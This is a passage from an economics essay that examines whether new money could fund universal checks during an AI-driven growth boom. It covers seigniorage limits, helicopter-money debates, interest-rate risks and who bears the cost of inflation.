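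Productivity statistics showed little benefit from AI by the end of 2025. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan cite Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco data on how efficiently the US turns labor and capital into output. This efficiency grew by an average of 1.11% a year after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, slightly below the historical average of 1.23%. These figures stop before the much more capable models of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do for output now.

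Fed officials disagree about how to respond. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has argued that AI's effect on supply justifies low interest rates, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, said in his speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change…* that it was "risky to rely on the prospect of higher productivity growth" to solve a current inflation problem. He expected AI to raise productivity growth eventually, but so far he could see a clear effect only on demand.

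By the fall of 2026, the forecasts had not moved much closer to Musk's. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) described lower inflation from AI as "possible, not yet evident". Fed governor Lisa Cook expected AI to keep adding to inflation in the near term and to reduce it modestly within a few years, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*. Modest disinflation would leave far less room for new money than the "massive" kind in Musk's post.

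Some historical evidence supports his view. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) finds that producer prices have risen more slowly in industries with unusually strong productivity growth than in other industries. But this only compares industries with each other. People who save money on cheap software can spend it on something else, so overall inflation may not fall by nearly as much.

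Inflation may also depend on who receives the gains from AI. Fabio Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, made this point in a September speech, described in Nordqvist (2026), *Bank of Italy says the way AI gains are shared could affect inflation*. One reason, Lenzu suggests, is that the people who gain from AI may save more of their income than the workers it displaces. Demand would then be weak, and new money would be less likely to raise prices. But the checks are meant for people who will spend them, so larger checks would leave less of this slack.

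### The revenue from a growing demand for money

If all these complications cancel out and velocity stays constant, we can calculate how much a government could spend by issuing money. Economists call the real resources it obtains this way seigniorage.

The calculation uses the money-to-income ratio, *k*, which is the money stock divided by a year's nominal GDP. It is the inverse of velocity. If *k* is constant, the money stock has to grow as fast as nominal GDP, which grows at roughly the inflation rate *π* plus the growth rate of real output *g*. The amount of money issued in a year is this growth rate times the existing stock. Since the stock is *k* times GDP, seigniorage as a share of GDP is

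*s* = *k*(*π* + *g*).

In *Seigniorage*, Buiter (2007) derives the exact version, in which (1 + *π*)(1 + *g*) − 1 replaces *π* + *g*. The approximate formula has two parts. The first, *kπ*, is the inflation tax. When prices rise, people have to add to their money balances to keep the same purchasing power, and the government spends what they add. The second, *kg*, is what Buiter calls the "real growth bonus", the extra money people want to hold because they are buying more. If prices are to stay stable, the government gets only the growth bonus.

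The result depends heavily on which money the government issues. In late 2025, US GDP was about $31 trillion a year. Cash in circulation was about $2.4 trillion (8% of GDP), all base money about $5.3 trillion (17%), and M2 about $22 trillion (just over 70%). The table rounds the base up to 20% and M2 down to 70%, and uses 2025 GDP to convert each result into a monthly payment for each of about 270 million US adults.

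| Money the government issues | *k* | Seigniorage at 2% growth | Seigniorage at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | 8% | 0.16% of GDP ($15 a month) | 2.4% of GDP ($230 a month) |
| All base money | 20% | 0.4% of GDP ($40 a month) | 6% of GDP ($575 a month) |
| All broad money | 70% | 1.4% of GDP ($135 a month) | 21% of GDP ($2,000 a month) |

Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or a little over a tenth of GDP. At 2% growth, close to the usual US rate, no row of the table comes near that amount. At 30% growth, which no large economy has ever sustained, base money would cover more than half the cost. Only the last row covers all of it, and that row requires a sovereign money reform that stops banks from creating deposits.

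Some of these figures are on the high side. The Fed pays interest on reserves, so that part of the monetary base isn't free money for the government. Foreigners hold perhaps half of all US cash, and their demand for it wouldn't necessarily grow with the US economy. At very high growth rates, the result also depends on when in the year the money stock is measured. With 30% growth, new cash comes to about 2.4% of GDP if the stock of cash equals 8% of the year's GDP at the start of the year, but about 1.8% if it equals 8% at the end.

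The formula also assumes that someone whose income doubles will want to hold twice as much money, which economists call an income elasticity of one. In the simplest textbook theory of why people keep cash, the elasticity is only one half, because it makes sense to manage larger sums more carefully. The growth bonus would then start half as large and keep shrinking. Once the economy had grown tenfold, people would hold cash worth only 2.5% of GDP instead of 8%.

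### A small share of a very large economy

Musk could reply that the size of the payment matters, not its share of GDP. If GDP grew 30% a year, it would be ten times larger in just under nine years. Seigniorage from cash alone would still be 2.4% of GDP, but that would be about $7.4 trillion a year, or $2,300 a month for each adult, at today's prices. This is more than twice the $1,000 payment, and it would require no inflation, taxes or change to the banking system.

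It is a strong reply if the aim is to protect people's absolute purchasing power. Someone who lost their job to AI could live on the check, and many goods would presumably be cheaper too. But the check would do very little for relative purchasing power, because GDP per adult would be about $1.15 million a year and someone with no other income would receive less than $28,000.

The more serious problem is that seigniorage depends on how fast the economy is growing, not on how rich it already is. Suppose growth falls back to 2% after those nine years, perhaps because the economy runs short of energy or land. The zero-inflation payment would drop from $2,300 a month to about $150, even though output would still be rising. The government would have to tax, borrow or accept inflation to maintain the checks people had come to depend on.

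Widerquist cites a study in which he and Jack Rossbach estimated that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from more than 9% half a century ago. That is slightly above the 2.4% in the table. But it must be a net cost, which leaves out the money that better-off people receive as UBI and pay back in tax. Sending every adult a check equal to the poverty line for a single person would cost about five times as much. So a growth bonus of this size could end poverty only if taxes recovered most of the money.

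Governments have rarely raised much more than this by issuing money. *Seigniorage Revenue and Monetary Policy* (Haslag, 1998) compared 67 countries from 1965 to 1994 and found that seigniorage averaged about 2% of output. About three-quarters of them collected less. Ghana collected the most, an average of 10%, which is about what the $1,000 payment would cost the US. In the typical country, most of the revenue must have come from inflation rather than growth, because base money grew by an average of 21% a year and real output by only 4%.

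### Accepting some inflation

A government that needed more than the growth bonus could issue more money and let prices rise. If *k* never changed, the formula would give the inflation rate required. With 2% growth, raising a tenth of GDP would require inflation of about 12% a year if the state issued all broad money, 48% if it issued only the base and 123% if it issued only cash.

These figures are too low, because people hold less money when it is losing value. In the 1950s, the economist Phillip Cagan studied hyperinflations and described this with the equation *k* = *k*₀e^(−*ηπ*). Here *k*₀ is the ratio when prices are stable, and *η* measures how strongly people react to inflation. Each additional percentage point of inflation cuts money holdings by the same percentage, so after some point the government loses more from the smaller stock of money than it gains from the higher inflation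 rate.

Suppose *k*₀ is 20%, growth is 2% and *η* is 1, a value chosen only to keep the numbers simple. The results below use continuously compounded inflation rates.

| Inflation | Money people hold, as a share of GDP | Seigniorage, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 18.1% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| 98% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 200% | 2.7% | 5.5% |

In this example the government can never raise a tenth of GDP, however much money it prints. Economists call the hump-shaped relationship between inflation and revenue a Laffer curve, after the idea that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue. With Cagan's equation, revenue always peaks at an inflation rate of 1/*η* − *g*. In his lecture notes *Government Revenue from Money Creation*, the economist Maurice Obstfeld compares the government to a monopolist whose product costs nothing to make. Without economic growth,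 its revenue peaks when a 1% increase in the inflation rate makes people hold 1% less money.

Growth lowers the inflation rate at which revenue peaks, as Buiter proves for a wide class of such equations. Inflation makes people hold less money, which shrinks both the revenue from growth and the base of the inflation tax. In the example, 30% growth moves the peak from 98% inflation to 70%. With that growth, the government would collect 6% of GDP with stable prices and 9.9% at the peak. An AI boom would therefore make inflation less attractive as a source of revenue, since the government would already collect most of the maximum with stable prices.

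A government that cares about its promises should stop even earlier. When people learn that inflation will be higher, they immediately try to get rid of some of their money. The price level jumps, and everyone who held money before the announcement loses. Obstfeld considers an "honest government" that has promised to prevent this jump. It has to withdraw the unwanted money at the start, for instance by selling bonds, and after counting that cost, its revenue peaks at a lower rate of inflation.

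Argentina came close to these limits. In *Seigniorage and Inflation*, Kiguel and Neumeyer (1995) applied Cagan's equation to monthly data from several periods between 1979 and 1988. They estimated that revenue peaked at inflation of about 20% a month when markets set interest rates, and 30% a month when the government controlled them. Even at 20% a month, prices rise about ninefold in a year. The government could raise at most around 7% of GDP at a stable inflation rate.

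Argentina's actual revenue from creating money was sometimes higher, but not for long. In 1982–84 the government collected 7.8% of GDP while inflation averaged 340% a year, and inflation doubled in 1983 and again in 1984. After a reform in 1985, revenue fell to 3.7% of GDP and inflation to 110% a year in 1986–87. In 1989 revenue reached about 9% of GDP and the country fell into hyperinflation. Revenue of a tenth of GDP every year, roughly the cost of the $1,000 payment, would have been well above the stable maximum that Kiguel and Neumeyer estimated.

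### Is there really a peak?

The Laffer curve may be partly a product of Cagan's equation. Benati (2023), in *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation Reconsidered*, points out that the equation produces a peak whatever the estimate of *η*, so fitting it to data can't show that a peak exists. He examined 20 hyperinflations, from the French Revolution to Venezuela in the 2010s, and found that faster money growth went with higher seigniorage at practically every rate of inflation.

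Benati thinks an equation that the economist Allan Meltzer proposed in 1963 fits better than Cagan's. In Cagan's equation, a rise in inflation from 10% to 20% has the same effect on people's money holdings as a rise from 100% to 110%. In Meltzer's, it has the same effect as a rise from 100% to 200%, because proportional changes matter. Money holdings then fall more and more slowly as inflation climbs, and revenue keeps rising as long as a 1% increase in the inflation rate reduces those holdings by less than 1%. Benati's estimates of that reduction are close to 0.5%.

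Cagan noticed that his equation fit poorly in the last months of the worst hyperinflations. He dropped some of those months from his analysis, although they best distinguish the two equations. In 1970 Robert Barro developed a more elaborate model, which allowed people to switch to other currencies, and reported that Cagan's average errors were about twice his own. Benati notes that Barro's model is compatible with the alternative equation. Kiguel and Neumeyer also left the hyperinflation of 1989 out of their estimates, so their peak for Argentina is open to the same criticism.

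The evidence against a peak is fairly convincing for hyperinflations, but it doesn't show that a government could raise any amount it liked. Benati measured seigniorage as an index for each country, which shows whether revenue rose or fell but not its share of GDP. His estimates also imply that raising more revenue takes disproportionately more inflation. If a 1% rise in inflation cuts money holdings by half a percent, revenue grows only with the square root of inflation, so raising five times as much takes money growth 25 times as fast. The average country in Haslag's sample raised 2% of GDP with money growing by about 1.6% a month. By this rule, raising 10% would take growth of more than 40% a month, close to the 50% monthly inflation that Cagan used to define hyperinflation.

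It might also be impossible to keep inflation steady at a high rate. In Cagan's model with rational expectations, inflation rises without limit only if the government tries to raise more than the maximum revenue that printing money can provide. In Benati's model, there is no maximum, but the high-inflation equilibrium is still unstable. If a shock pushes inflation above that equilibrium, people hold less money, so the government has to print faster to buy the same quantity of goods, which makes people hold even less. A government that promised checks with fixed purchasing power would be exposed to this because it could not let the payments lose value after a shock.

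## Is new money cheaper than borrowing or taxing?

Taxes and borrowing can raise far more than governments have usually obtained by issuing money, so the case for new money depends on its being cheaper. It appears to be cheaper, because a government that borrows $1,000 at 4% interest and never repays it owes $40 a year forever, while one that hands out $1,000 in banknotes owes nothing. Economists disagree about whether a government could save that $40 a year.

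### Friedman's helicopter

In 1969 Milton Friedman imagined a helicopter that "drops an additional $1000 in bills from the sky" over a community where everyone is sure this will never happen again. People have more money than they want to hold, so they try to spend the extra. But each purchase only moves the bills to somebody else, so the community as a whole can't get rid of them. If output can't rise, prices go up until people are content to hold the larger amount.

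Friedman meant this as a classroom device, not a proposal, according to an article from the Cato Institute. In 1948 he had proposed that governments issue money to cover their deficits in recessions and use the surpluses of good years to withdraw it. The helicopter entered policy debates decades later, because of deflation in Japan. In 2002 Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, mentioned it in a speech about preventing deflation in the US, which earned him the nickname "Helicopter Ben".

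Buiter (2014), in *The Simple Analytics of Helicopter Money*, worked out when a permanent issue of money is certain to raise demand. He sets three conditions:

1. Money must be useful for something besides the interest it pays, such as making payments. Otherwise nobody would hold it when bonds pay more.
2. Money must be irredeemable, meaning that its holders can't make the state exchange it for anything else. A £10 note carries a promise to pay the bearer £10, but the Bank of England will only swap it for other notes.
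3. Money must have some value, because a gift of worthless paper makes nobody richer.

Under these conditions, Buiter proves that the state can raise household demand as much as it likes, even among people who plan very far ahead. If the government borrowed to send them a $1,000 check, these people might save all of it because they would expect higher taxes later. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence. If the interest rate is 4% and the government creates the money instead, it avoids paying $40 in interest every year, a saving worth $1,000 today. Taxpayers are $1,000 richer, so they spend more. If interest rates stay at zero forever, there is no interest to avoid, but people still have an asset that the state never has to redeem.

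Buiter's proof is about what households want to buy at given prices, and it leaves open whether output or prices would respond. He defines helicopter money as base money that pays no interest. He acknowledges that if base money lost its special usefulness for payments, it would have to pay as much interest as bonds, and the government would save no interest.

### Where the new money ends up

Borio, Disyatat and Zabai (2016) argue in *Helicopter Money* that the central bank would have to pay interest on most of the new money anyway. People keep only as much cash as they find convenient and deposit the rest, so nearly all the new money ends up as bank reserves. Banks can lend unwanted reserves to one another, but this doesn't reduce the total. Unless the central bank pays interest on reserves, banks with too many will lend them overnight at almost any rate above zero, driving that rate down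 to zero.

In a slump this does little harm, since the central bank wants low rates anyway. When the economy recovers and the central bank wants to raise rates to prevent inflation, it has three options. The table shows what each would cost if the government had issued $1 trillion and the central bank wanted a rate of 4%.

| What the central bank does | Yearly cost | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
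| Pays 4% on the new reserves | $40 billion for the state | Borrowing |
| Makes banks hold the new reserves without interest | $40 billion for banks and their customers | A tax |
| Leaves interest rates at zero | No interest, but no control over rates | Permanent monetary financing |

The Fed has used the first option since the 2008 financial crisis. If it pays 4% on reserves, no bank will lend to another for much less, so the Fed can keep the market rate near 4% however many reserves there are. But the Fed passes its profits to the Treasury, so each dollar of interest it pays to banks eventually leaves the Treasury with a dollar less, just as interest on a bond would.

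Under the second option, a bank must hold an asset that earns nothing, funded by deposits on which it may have to pay interest. In a later newspaper article, *Helicopter money*, Borio and Disyatat (2016) expect that banks could pass this cost on by widening the gap between the rates they charge borrowers and pay savers. The third option would preserve the free lunch, but the central bank could never again raise interest rates to fight inflation.

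Cash is an exception, since it pays no interest and people choose to hold it. But the government already benefits from this. When the public wants another $1,000 in cash, the Fed can issue it and buy a bond, and the interest on the bond goes to the Treasury. If the Fed gives the $1,000 away instead, the Treasury loses that interest. The Cato Institute article calls this forgone seigniorage the opportunity cost of helicopter money. Growing demand for cash could therefore finance only small payments, and even those would leave less money for the rest of the budget.

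Bossone (2016), in *The true costs of helicopter money*, rejects the comparison with a tax. He thinks banks don't need a reward for holding reserves, because reserves are perfectly safe and liquid. Interest on reserves is therefore a subsidy, he argues, and ending a subsidy is not a tax. This is a reasonable argument about what banks deserve, but banks that must hold $1 trillion in reserves without interest still earn $40 billion less than if they held Treasury bills.

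Bossone argues more persuasively that helicopter money permanently adds to people's wealth even if the central bank doesn't promise to keep the same quantity of reserves forever or never to raise rates. The bank could pay out the money in a slump and later drain the reserves by selling other assets. It would keep control of inflation, but instead of paying interest on those reserves, it would lose the income from the assets it sold.

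### Turner's reply

Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator and a supporter of monetary financing, accepts that the costs are equivalent. If the government creates an amount *Q* and the interest rate is *i*, somebody will eventually bear a cost of *Qi* a year. But he argues that new money is still better than borrowing at raising demand, because its cost arises only after demand has risen.

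Suppose interest rates are near zero, inflation is too low, and the US government creates 1% of GDP, about $170 billion when Turner was writing, and gives it to the public. If people save the whole amount, demand stays weak, rates stay at zero and nobody bears any cost. If they spend some of it, output or prices rise, and the central bank eventually raises rates. At a rate of 3%, interest on the $170 billion would cost $5.1 billion a year.

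Turner thinks people would spend at least some of the new money. Those who expect prices to rise would want to buy sooner, and those who don't would feel richer. If there are idle workers and factories, people may also correctly expect higher incomes. With a bond-financed payment, by contrast, everyone might save the money to pay the taxes they expect, leaving spending unchanged. Turner compares the bond-financed payment to giving someone $10,000 that they must repay whatever happens, and the new money to giving them $10,000 that they must repay only if inflation has reduced its value. They are more likely to spend the money in the second case.

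This is a good answer to the claim that money-financed checks can't raise demand. It is less clear that ordinary borrowing works very differently. If the Treasury paid for the checks with three-month bills and kept replacing them, the interest would also stay near zero until rates rose. Checks funded this way would raise demand less only if people expected taxes to repay the bills, and many households short of cash would spend a check without thinking about future taxes.

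Turner's reply also assumes the economy starts in a slump. If demand is already strong and rates are at 4%, as they might be in an AI boom, the state or the banks bear the cost from the first day.

### Tiered reserves

A central bank can combine the first two options by dividing reserves into tiers. It could require a bank to hold $80 in reserves without interest, then pay 4% on any reserves above that. A bank with $100 in reserves would earn 4% on only $20. But each extra dollar still earns 4%, so the bank won't lend reserves to other banks for much less, and the central bank keeps control of the market rate. Turner cites this arrangement as proof that a central bank can pay no interest on some reserves without keeping interest rates at zero forever.

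If the central bank instead paid interest on the first $80 and nothing on the rest, extra reserves would push market rates down. Carter and Mendes (2020), in *The Power of Helicopter Money Revisited*, think these lower rates could produce some of the stimulus that simple theories predict. They expect little extra stimulus from Turner's version, which leaves rates unchanged.

Turner sees another use for reserves that earn no interest. When demand recovers, banks may lend much more, which could make the original payment more inflationary than the government intended. Requiring banks to hold more of these reserves would discourage some of that lending. But Turner admits that the size and timing of the effect are uncertain, so he recommends small payments and a cautious approach.

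### How much difference does financing make?

In *The effects of a money-financed fiscal stimulus*, Galí (2020) simulated a tax cut that starts at 1% of output and halves every quarter. The cut totals half a percent of a year's output and has the same effect in the model as a transfer to the public. When the government borrows to fund it, output and inflation don't change, because people save the money to pay future taxes. When the government creates the money, output rises by about 0.5% at first, and annual inflation peaks about 0.4 percentage points higher after a year.

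New money raises output only if prices are slow to adjust. With fully flexible prices, it raises prices and leaves output unchanged. Galí also simulated a slump in which, for six quarters, interest rates can't fall far enough. A money-financed tax cut of 1% of output, kept up for the whole slump, more than halved the fall in both output and inflation.

Galí assumes that the new money pays no interest, an assumption Borio and colleagues attacked. Carter and Mendes, two economists at the Bank of Canada, modeled reserves that do pay interest. In that version, the central bank can create money for the government and still set market rates as usual, so output and inflation are the same as with borrowing. Even in their version without interest, the extra stimulus comes only from lower interest rates, and a government that borrowed could get the same result if the central bank promised to keep rates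 low for longer. Carter and Mendes add that monetary financing could still make a difference in practice if it led politicians to approve larger or faster payments.

The effects can also be hard to control. In *Money-Financed Fiscal Programs* (English, Erceg and Lopez-Salido, 2017), the government buys goods and services worth 1% of a year's GDP, spread over several years, and pays for them with a permanent increase in currency. GDP rises by nearly 1.5% and government debt falls relative to GDP, but the price level ends up 10% higher. People in the model hold currency worth only about a tenth of a year's consumption, so prices have to rise a lot before they want to hold the extra currency. If they held half as much, prices would rise by 20%.

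These results assume everyone believes the central bank will let prices rise. If people in the model instead expect it to withdraw the money later, and change their minds only gradually, output and inflation peak after six or seven years. By then the recession that justified the program would probably be over. English and colleagues studied government purchases, not checks, so their output figures don't apply directly to checks, but the arithmetic relating currency to prices does. Paying every US adult $1,000 a month would cost about ten times as much each year as their whole program.

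### Borrowing now can mean printing later

Borrowing instead of creating money can lead to more inflation in the end, as Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace showed in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (1981). This matters because, if new money usually costs as much as debt, a government might prefer to borrow to avoid the risk of inflation. Sargent and Wallace considered a government that runs deficits whatever the central bank does. If the central bank creates little money now, the government has to borrow more, and interest makes the debt grow. When investors won't hold any more debt relative to the size of the economy, the central bank has to create money to pay for the deficits and some of the interest.

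Suppose a government with no debt spends 2% of GDP more than it collects each year, not counting interest. The economy grows by 2% a year, and government bonds pay 5% after inflation. If the government issues money from the start, it needs seigniorage of 2% of GDP. If it borrows for 20 years instead, its debt reaches about 53% of GDP. To stop the debt from growing further relative to GDP, it then needs seigniorage of about 3.6% of GDP. With the money demand assumed in the earlier example of Cagan's equation, raising that much would require inflation of about 20% a year instead of 9%.

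Sargent and Wallace also gave what they called a spectacular example, in which tighter money raises inflation immediately because people foresee the later inflation and want to hold less money today. *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* (Werning 2024) offers a variant of this example that strengthens their conclusions.

Buiter, in *Comment on T.J. Sargent and N. Wallace*, points out that Sargent and Wallace's result assumes that the public will hold only a limited amount of debt, and that the government chooses its deficit first and leaves the central bank to adapt. If the government instead raised taxes when its debt became too large, the central bank would not have to create the money. Dotsey (1996), in *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, found only a small effect in a model fitted to the US economy, but US deficits were modest then.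 A government that had promised everyone a permanent income and ruled out taxes to pay for it would be much closer to the case Sargent and Wallace had in mind.

The arithmetic also reverses if the economy grows faster than the interest rate. EconPol (2020), a network of European research institutes, explains that existing debt then shrinks relative to GDP unless the government keeps adding to it. If bonds paid 2% after inflation and the economy grew by 5%, the government in the example could borrow to cover its 2% deficit forever, without raising taxes or creating money, and its debt would never exceed 70% of GDP.

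### Would AI make interest rates rise?

An AI boom might seem to guarantee this favorable case, but people and firms that expect fast growth save less and borrow more, which tends to raise interest rates. A simple textbook formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*.

Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, *ρ* measures impatience, and *γ* measures how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies 21%. If *γ* is 2, the value that English and colleagues use, growth of 20% implies 41%.

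Some central bankers expect AI to have this effect on a smaller scale. The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026) quotes Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, as saying that lasting increases in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate "at least temporarily". The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Economists at the Chicago Fed add that this happens only if people expect the growth, since unexpected gains give them no reason to spend in advance.

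The bond investor PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that existing evidence gives little support to the popular view that AI will raise neutral rates. Rates might also rise less than the formula predicts if most of the gains went to wealthy people who saved them. The formula treats everyone as one average household, which poorly describes an economy where a few people own the machines.

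Suppose prices are stable and the government sends out checks worth 10% of today's GDP every year for ten years, keeping their purchasing power fixed as the economy grows. It pays for them with new reserves, pays market interest on those reserves, and issues more reserves to cover the interest. The last three columns show the results as shares of GDP, and the final column leaves out the cost of the eleventh year's checks.

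| Growth | Interest rate | New reserves after ten years | Interest in year 11 | Taxes needed in year 11 to stop reserves from outgrowing GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 94% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 2.1% | None |
| 20% | 21% | 44% | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 41% | 118% | 40% | 21% |

If growth is 20% and the interest rate is 10%, the government gets the money almost for free, but selling short-term bonds at the same rate would work just as well. At 21% interest, it can still cover most of the interest by issuing more reserves, because GDP is growing almost as fast. But in the eleventh year the interest is almost six times as large as the checks, and it goes mostly to people with savings. At 41% interest, the debt grows much faster than GDP. A tax of only 1.3% of GDP would have paid for the eleventh year's checks, because the economy is so much larger by then.

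Reserves could even cost more than ordinary long-term borrowing. A government that sold a 30-year bond at 3% just before an unexpected boom would keep paying $30 a year on each $1,000. If it had issued reserves instead, it would pay $210 a year once the central bank raised its rate to 21%. The economists Steve Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Stakes of the Helicopter Money Debate*, warn about this risk and call the apparent saving from issuing reserves instead of long-term bonds an illusion. The post replies that helicopter money removes the risk of rising rates, but this is true only if the reserves never pay interest.

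The government could stop paying interest on the reserves and require banks to hold them anyway. At a market rate of 21%, each $1,000 of those reserves would cost a bank $210 a year in lost income. Banks would try to recover this from their customers, and savers would have a strong reason to move their money into investment funds if they could.

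## Whose purchasing power pays for the new money?

Savers who can move their money out of banks avoid part of the loss in purchasing power that new money causes, so people who can't move theirs bear more of it. This complicates Musk's proposal, because its checks are meant to give people who own no machines a larger share of output. The checks will do that only if machine owners hold much of the money that loses value.

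### One hundred people, one hundred units

In a hypothetical economy, 100 people produce 100 units of goods in each round and sell them for $1 each. Ten people own the machines and receive 90% of the revenue, or $9 each. The other 90 people share the remaining $10, about 11 cents each. Everyone receives their income at the end of one round and spends it in the next. Before the next round of spending, the state creates $25 and gives each person 25 cents.

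The non-owners now have $32.50 and the owners have $92.50. If they all spend everything and the machines can't produce more, $125 buys 100 units, so the price rises to $1.25. The non-owners get 26 units instead of 10, and the owners get 74 instead of 90. The new money has made shares of output less unequal, even though prices have risen by the same percentage as the money supply.

But the $125 is also the revenue of the businesses that sold the goods. The owners receive 90% of it, or $112.50, and the non-owners receive $12.50. If the state sends no more checks, the owners buy 90 units in the next round, just as they did before the first check.

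The state therefore has to keep paying. If it pays the same $25 every round, each check buys less than the last and the non-owners' share shrinks. To keep their share at 26%, the state has to raise the payment by 25% every round, as fast as prices rise.

| Round | Price if the state always pays $25 | Non-owners' share of output | Payment that keeps their share at 26% | Price with that payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
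| 1 | $1.25 | 26% | $25 | $1.25 |
| 2 | $1.50 | 23% | $31 | $1.56 |
| 3 | $1.75 | 21% | $39 | $1.95 |
| 10 | $3.50 | 16% | $186 | $9.31 |

The owners lose 16 units in the first round because they hold $90 when the price rises, not because they own machines. Each dollar loses a fifth of its purchasing power, so the owners lose 18 units and the non-owners lose 2. This inflation tax raises 20 units. The checks give 18 of those units to the non-owners and 2 to the owners. In general, an equal payment of new money benefits people who hold less money than average, at the expense of people who hold more.

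Owners who understand this will try not to hold money. Suppose they take their 90 units straight from their own machines and trade with one another by swapping shares. Only the non-owners still use money, and they have $10 to buy the other 10 units. The state again gives everyone 25 cents, which brings total spending to $35 and raises the price from $1 to $3.50. The owners spend their $2.50 on 0.7 units, in addition to the 90 they already have. The payments therefore leave the non-owners slightly poorer, with 9.3 units instead of 10.

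That is an extreme case. If the owners kept only half of their income out of money, the non-owners would get about 22 units.

The example also makes new money look more effective than it would be, because people in it hold money worth a whole round's output. Americans hold base money worth only about a fifth of a year's output, so by that measure a round would last about ten weeks. If prices rose by 25% every round, they would triple in a year. People would then hold less money, as in Cagan's equation, and the transfer would shrink.

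### Who pays if prices stay the same?

Musk expects output to grow fast enough to prevent inflation. Suppose better machines raise output to 125 units in the same round that the state pays out its first $25. The price stays at $1. The non-owners buy 32.5 units and the owners 92.5. Both groups have more than before, so neither seems to have paid for the checks.

Without the checks, however, the price would have fallen to 80 cents, and the owners' $90 would have bought 112.5 units. The state has given the non-owners 20 units that the owners would otherwise have bought at the lower price. People who hold money still bear the cost, but they may not notice it, which could make the checks easier to defend politically than a tax.

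As in Imas's example, prices can also stay the same without growth if the owners don't spend everything they receive. Suppose output is back at 100 units, and each round the non-owners spend their $32.50 while the owners spend $67.50 and keep $25. Total spending is then $100, so the price remains $1. The state can send out another $25 every round without causing inflation, and the non-owners get 32.5 units each time.

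After ten rounds, the owners have saved $250. If they spend it all in the eleventh round, total spending reaches $375 and the price rises to $3.75. The non-owners still receive their checks, but they can buy only 8.7 units, fewer than before the checks began. In effect, the owners had been lending their share of output and now want it back. If the state had paid the owners 5% interest per round in new money, they would have about $314 to spend instead of $250.

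If the owners never want to spend the money, the non-owners keep what they gained, but the owners decide how long those gains last.

In all these cases, the same ten people still own the machines and receive 90% of the revenue. The non-owners could change that by buying shares with their checks, but people who need the money for food probably won't.

### Who loses from unexpected inflation?

The example includes only money, but inflation reduces the value of every sum fixed in dollars. If prices unexpectedly rise by 25%, a saver with $100,000 in bonds loses a fifth of their purchasing power. The lender on a $300,000 fixed-rate mortgage also loses a fifth of the loan's real value, which the homeowner gains.

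*Inflation and the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth* (Doepke and Schneider, 2006) estimates who would gain and lose in the US if inflation were five percentage points higher than expected for ten years. It counts what people own and owe directly and what they hold through funds and companies. The high estimate assumes that nobody adjusts, so every fixed sum loses 39% of its value. The low estimate assumes that everyone learns at the start that inflation will be higher and switches to inflation-protected assets as soon as their old ones mature.

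| Gain or loss, as a share of GDP (1989 data) | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Households that lose | −5.7% | −15.2% |
| Households that gain | +3.5% | +7.9% |
| Government | +5.2% | +13.0% |
| Foreigners | −3.2% | −5.2% |

The households that lose from inflation are mostly rich and old. The wealthiest tenth bear about two-thirds of household losses, mainly because they own many bonds. About three-quarters of the gains go to middle-class households under 45, many of which have mortgages. By 2001 foreigners owned far more dollar assets than before, and they would have lost the equivalent of 4.8% to 7.7% of US GDP. American households as a group would have roughly broken even.

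These figures are encouraging for supporters of new money. If the government shared out its gain equally, it would take from rich bondholders and foreigners to pay everyone. But it could do so only once, because lenders would demand higher interest once they knew what to expect. At 1989 levels of debt, the government's whole gain from ten years of extra inflation would pay for six to fifteen months of $1,000 checks. The gain would be larger now, because the US government owes much more relative to GDP.

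In *Who Bears the Costs of Inflation?*, Pallotti, Paz-Pardo and colleagues (2023) studied the four largest euro-area countries in 2021–23, when prices rose by 14% to 20%. The average household lost the equivalent of about 3% of three years' income in France and Spain, 7% in Germany and 9% in Italy. German and Italian retirees lost up to 14%, while young households in France gained up to 7%. Across the four countries, about a quarter of households gained, as did most of the governments.

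In the euro area's 2021-22 inflation surge, rich and poor households lost about equally in proportion to their income. Food and energy prices rose the most and take up more of a poor household's budget, but rents rose slowly, which offset much of the difference. Among retirees, those with middle incomes fared worst, because poorer retirees had less to lose and richer ones had more of their wealth in property. *The unequal impact of the 2021-22 inflation surge on euro area households* (Pallotti, Paz-Pardo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that middle-income retirees lost 11% of two years' income on their deposits and other fixed sums alone.

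Wages also fell behind prices. In the example, the non-owners' earnings catch up after one round, but in 2021–22 wages and pensions adjusted so slowly that the median European household lost 4% of its income. People who live on wages could therefore lose some of what they gained from a check, at least for a few years.

This episode is an imperfect guide to money-financed checks because it began largely with energy prices, and the cause of inflation seems to matter a lot. *Are Inflationary Shocks Regressive?* (Del Canto, Grigsby and colleagues, 2023) finds that in the US, inflation from oil shocks hurts poorer households more, while monetary expansions favor them. In both cases, the main reason is the change in asset prices rather than in goods prices or wages. This is only indirect evidence about checks, though, because the monetary expansions that economists usually study are interest rate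 cuts.

Surprise inflation may cause further inflation, because it shifts wealth from savers to debtors, who tend to spend more of it. Using a model of the US, Pallotti estimates that the shift caused by the 2021–22 inflation raised total consumption by about 0.5% in 2023, which pushed prices up further.

### What if everyone expects it?

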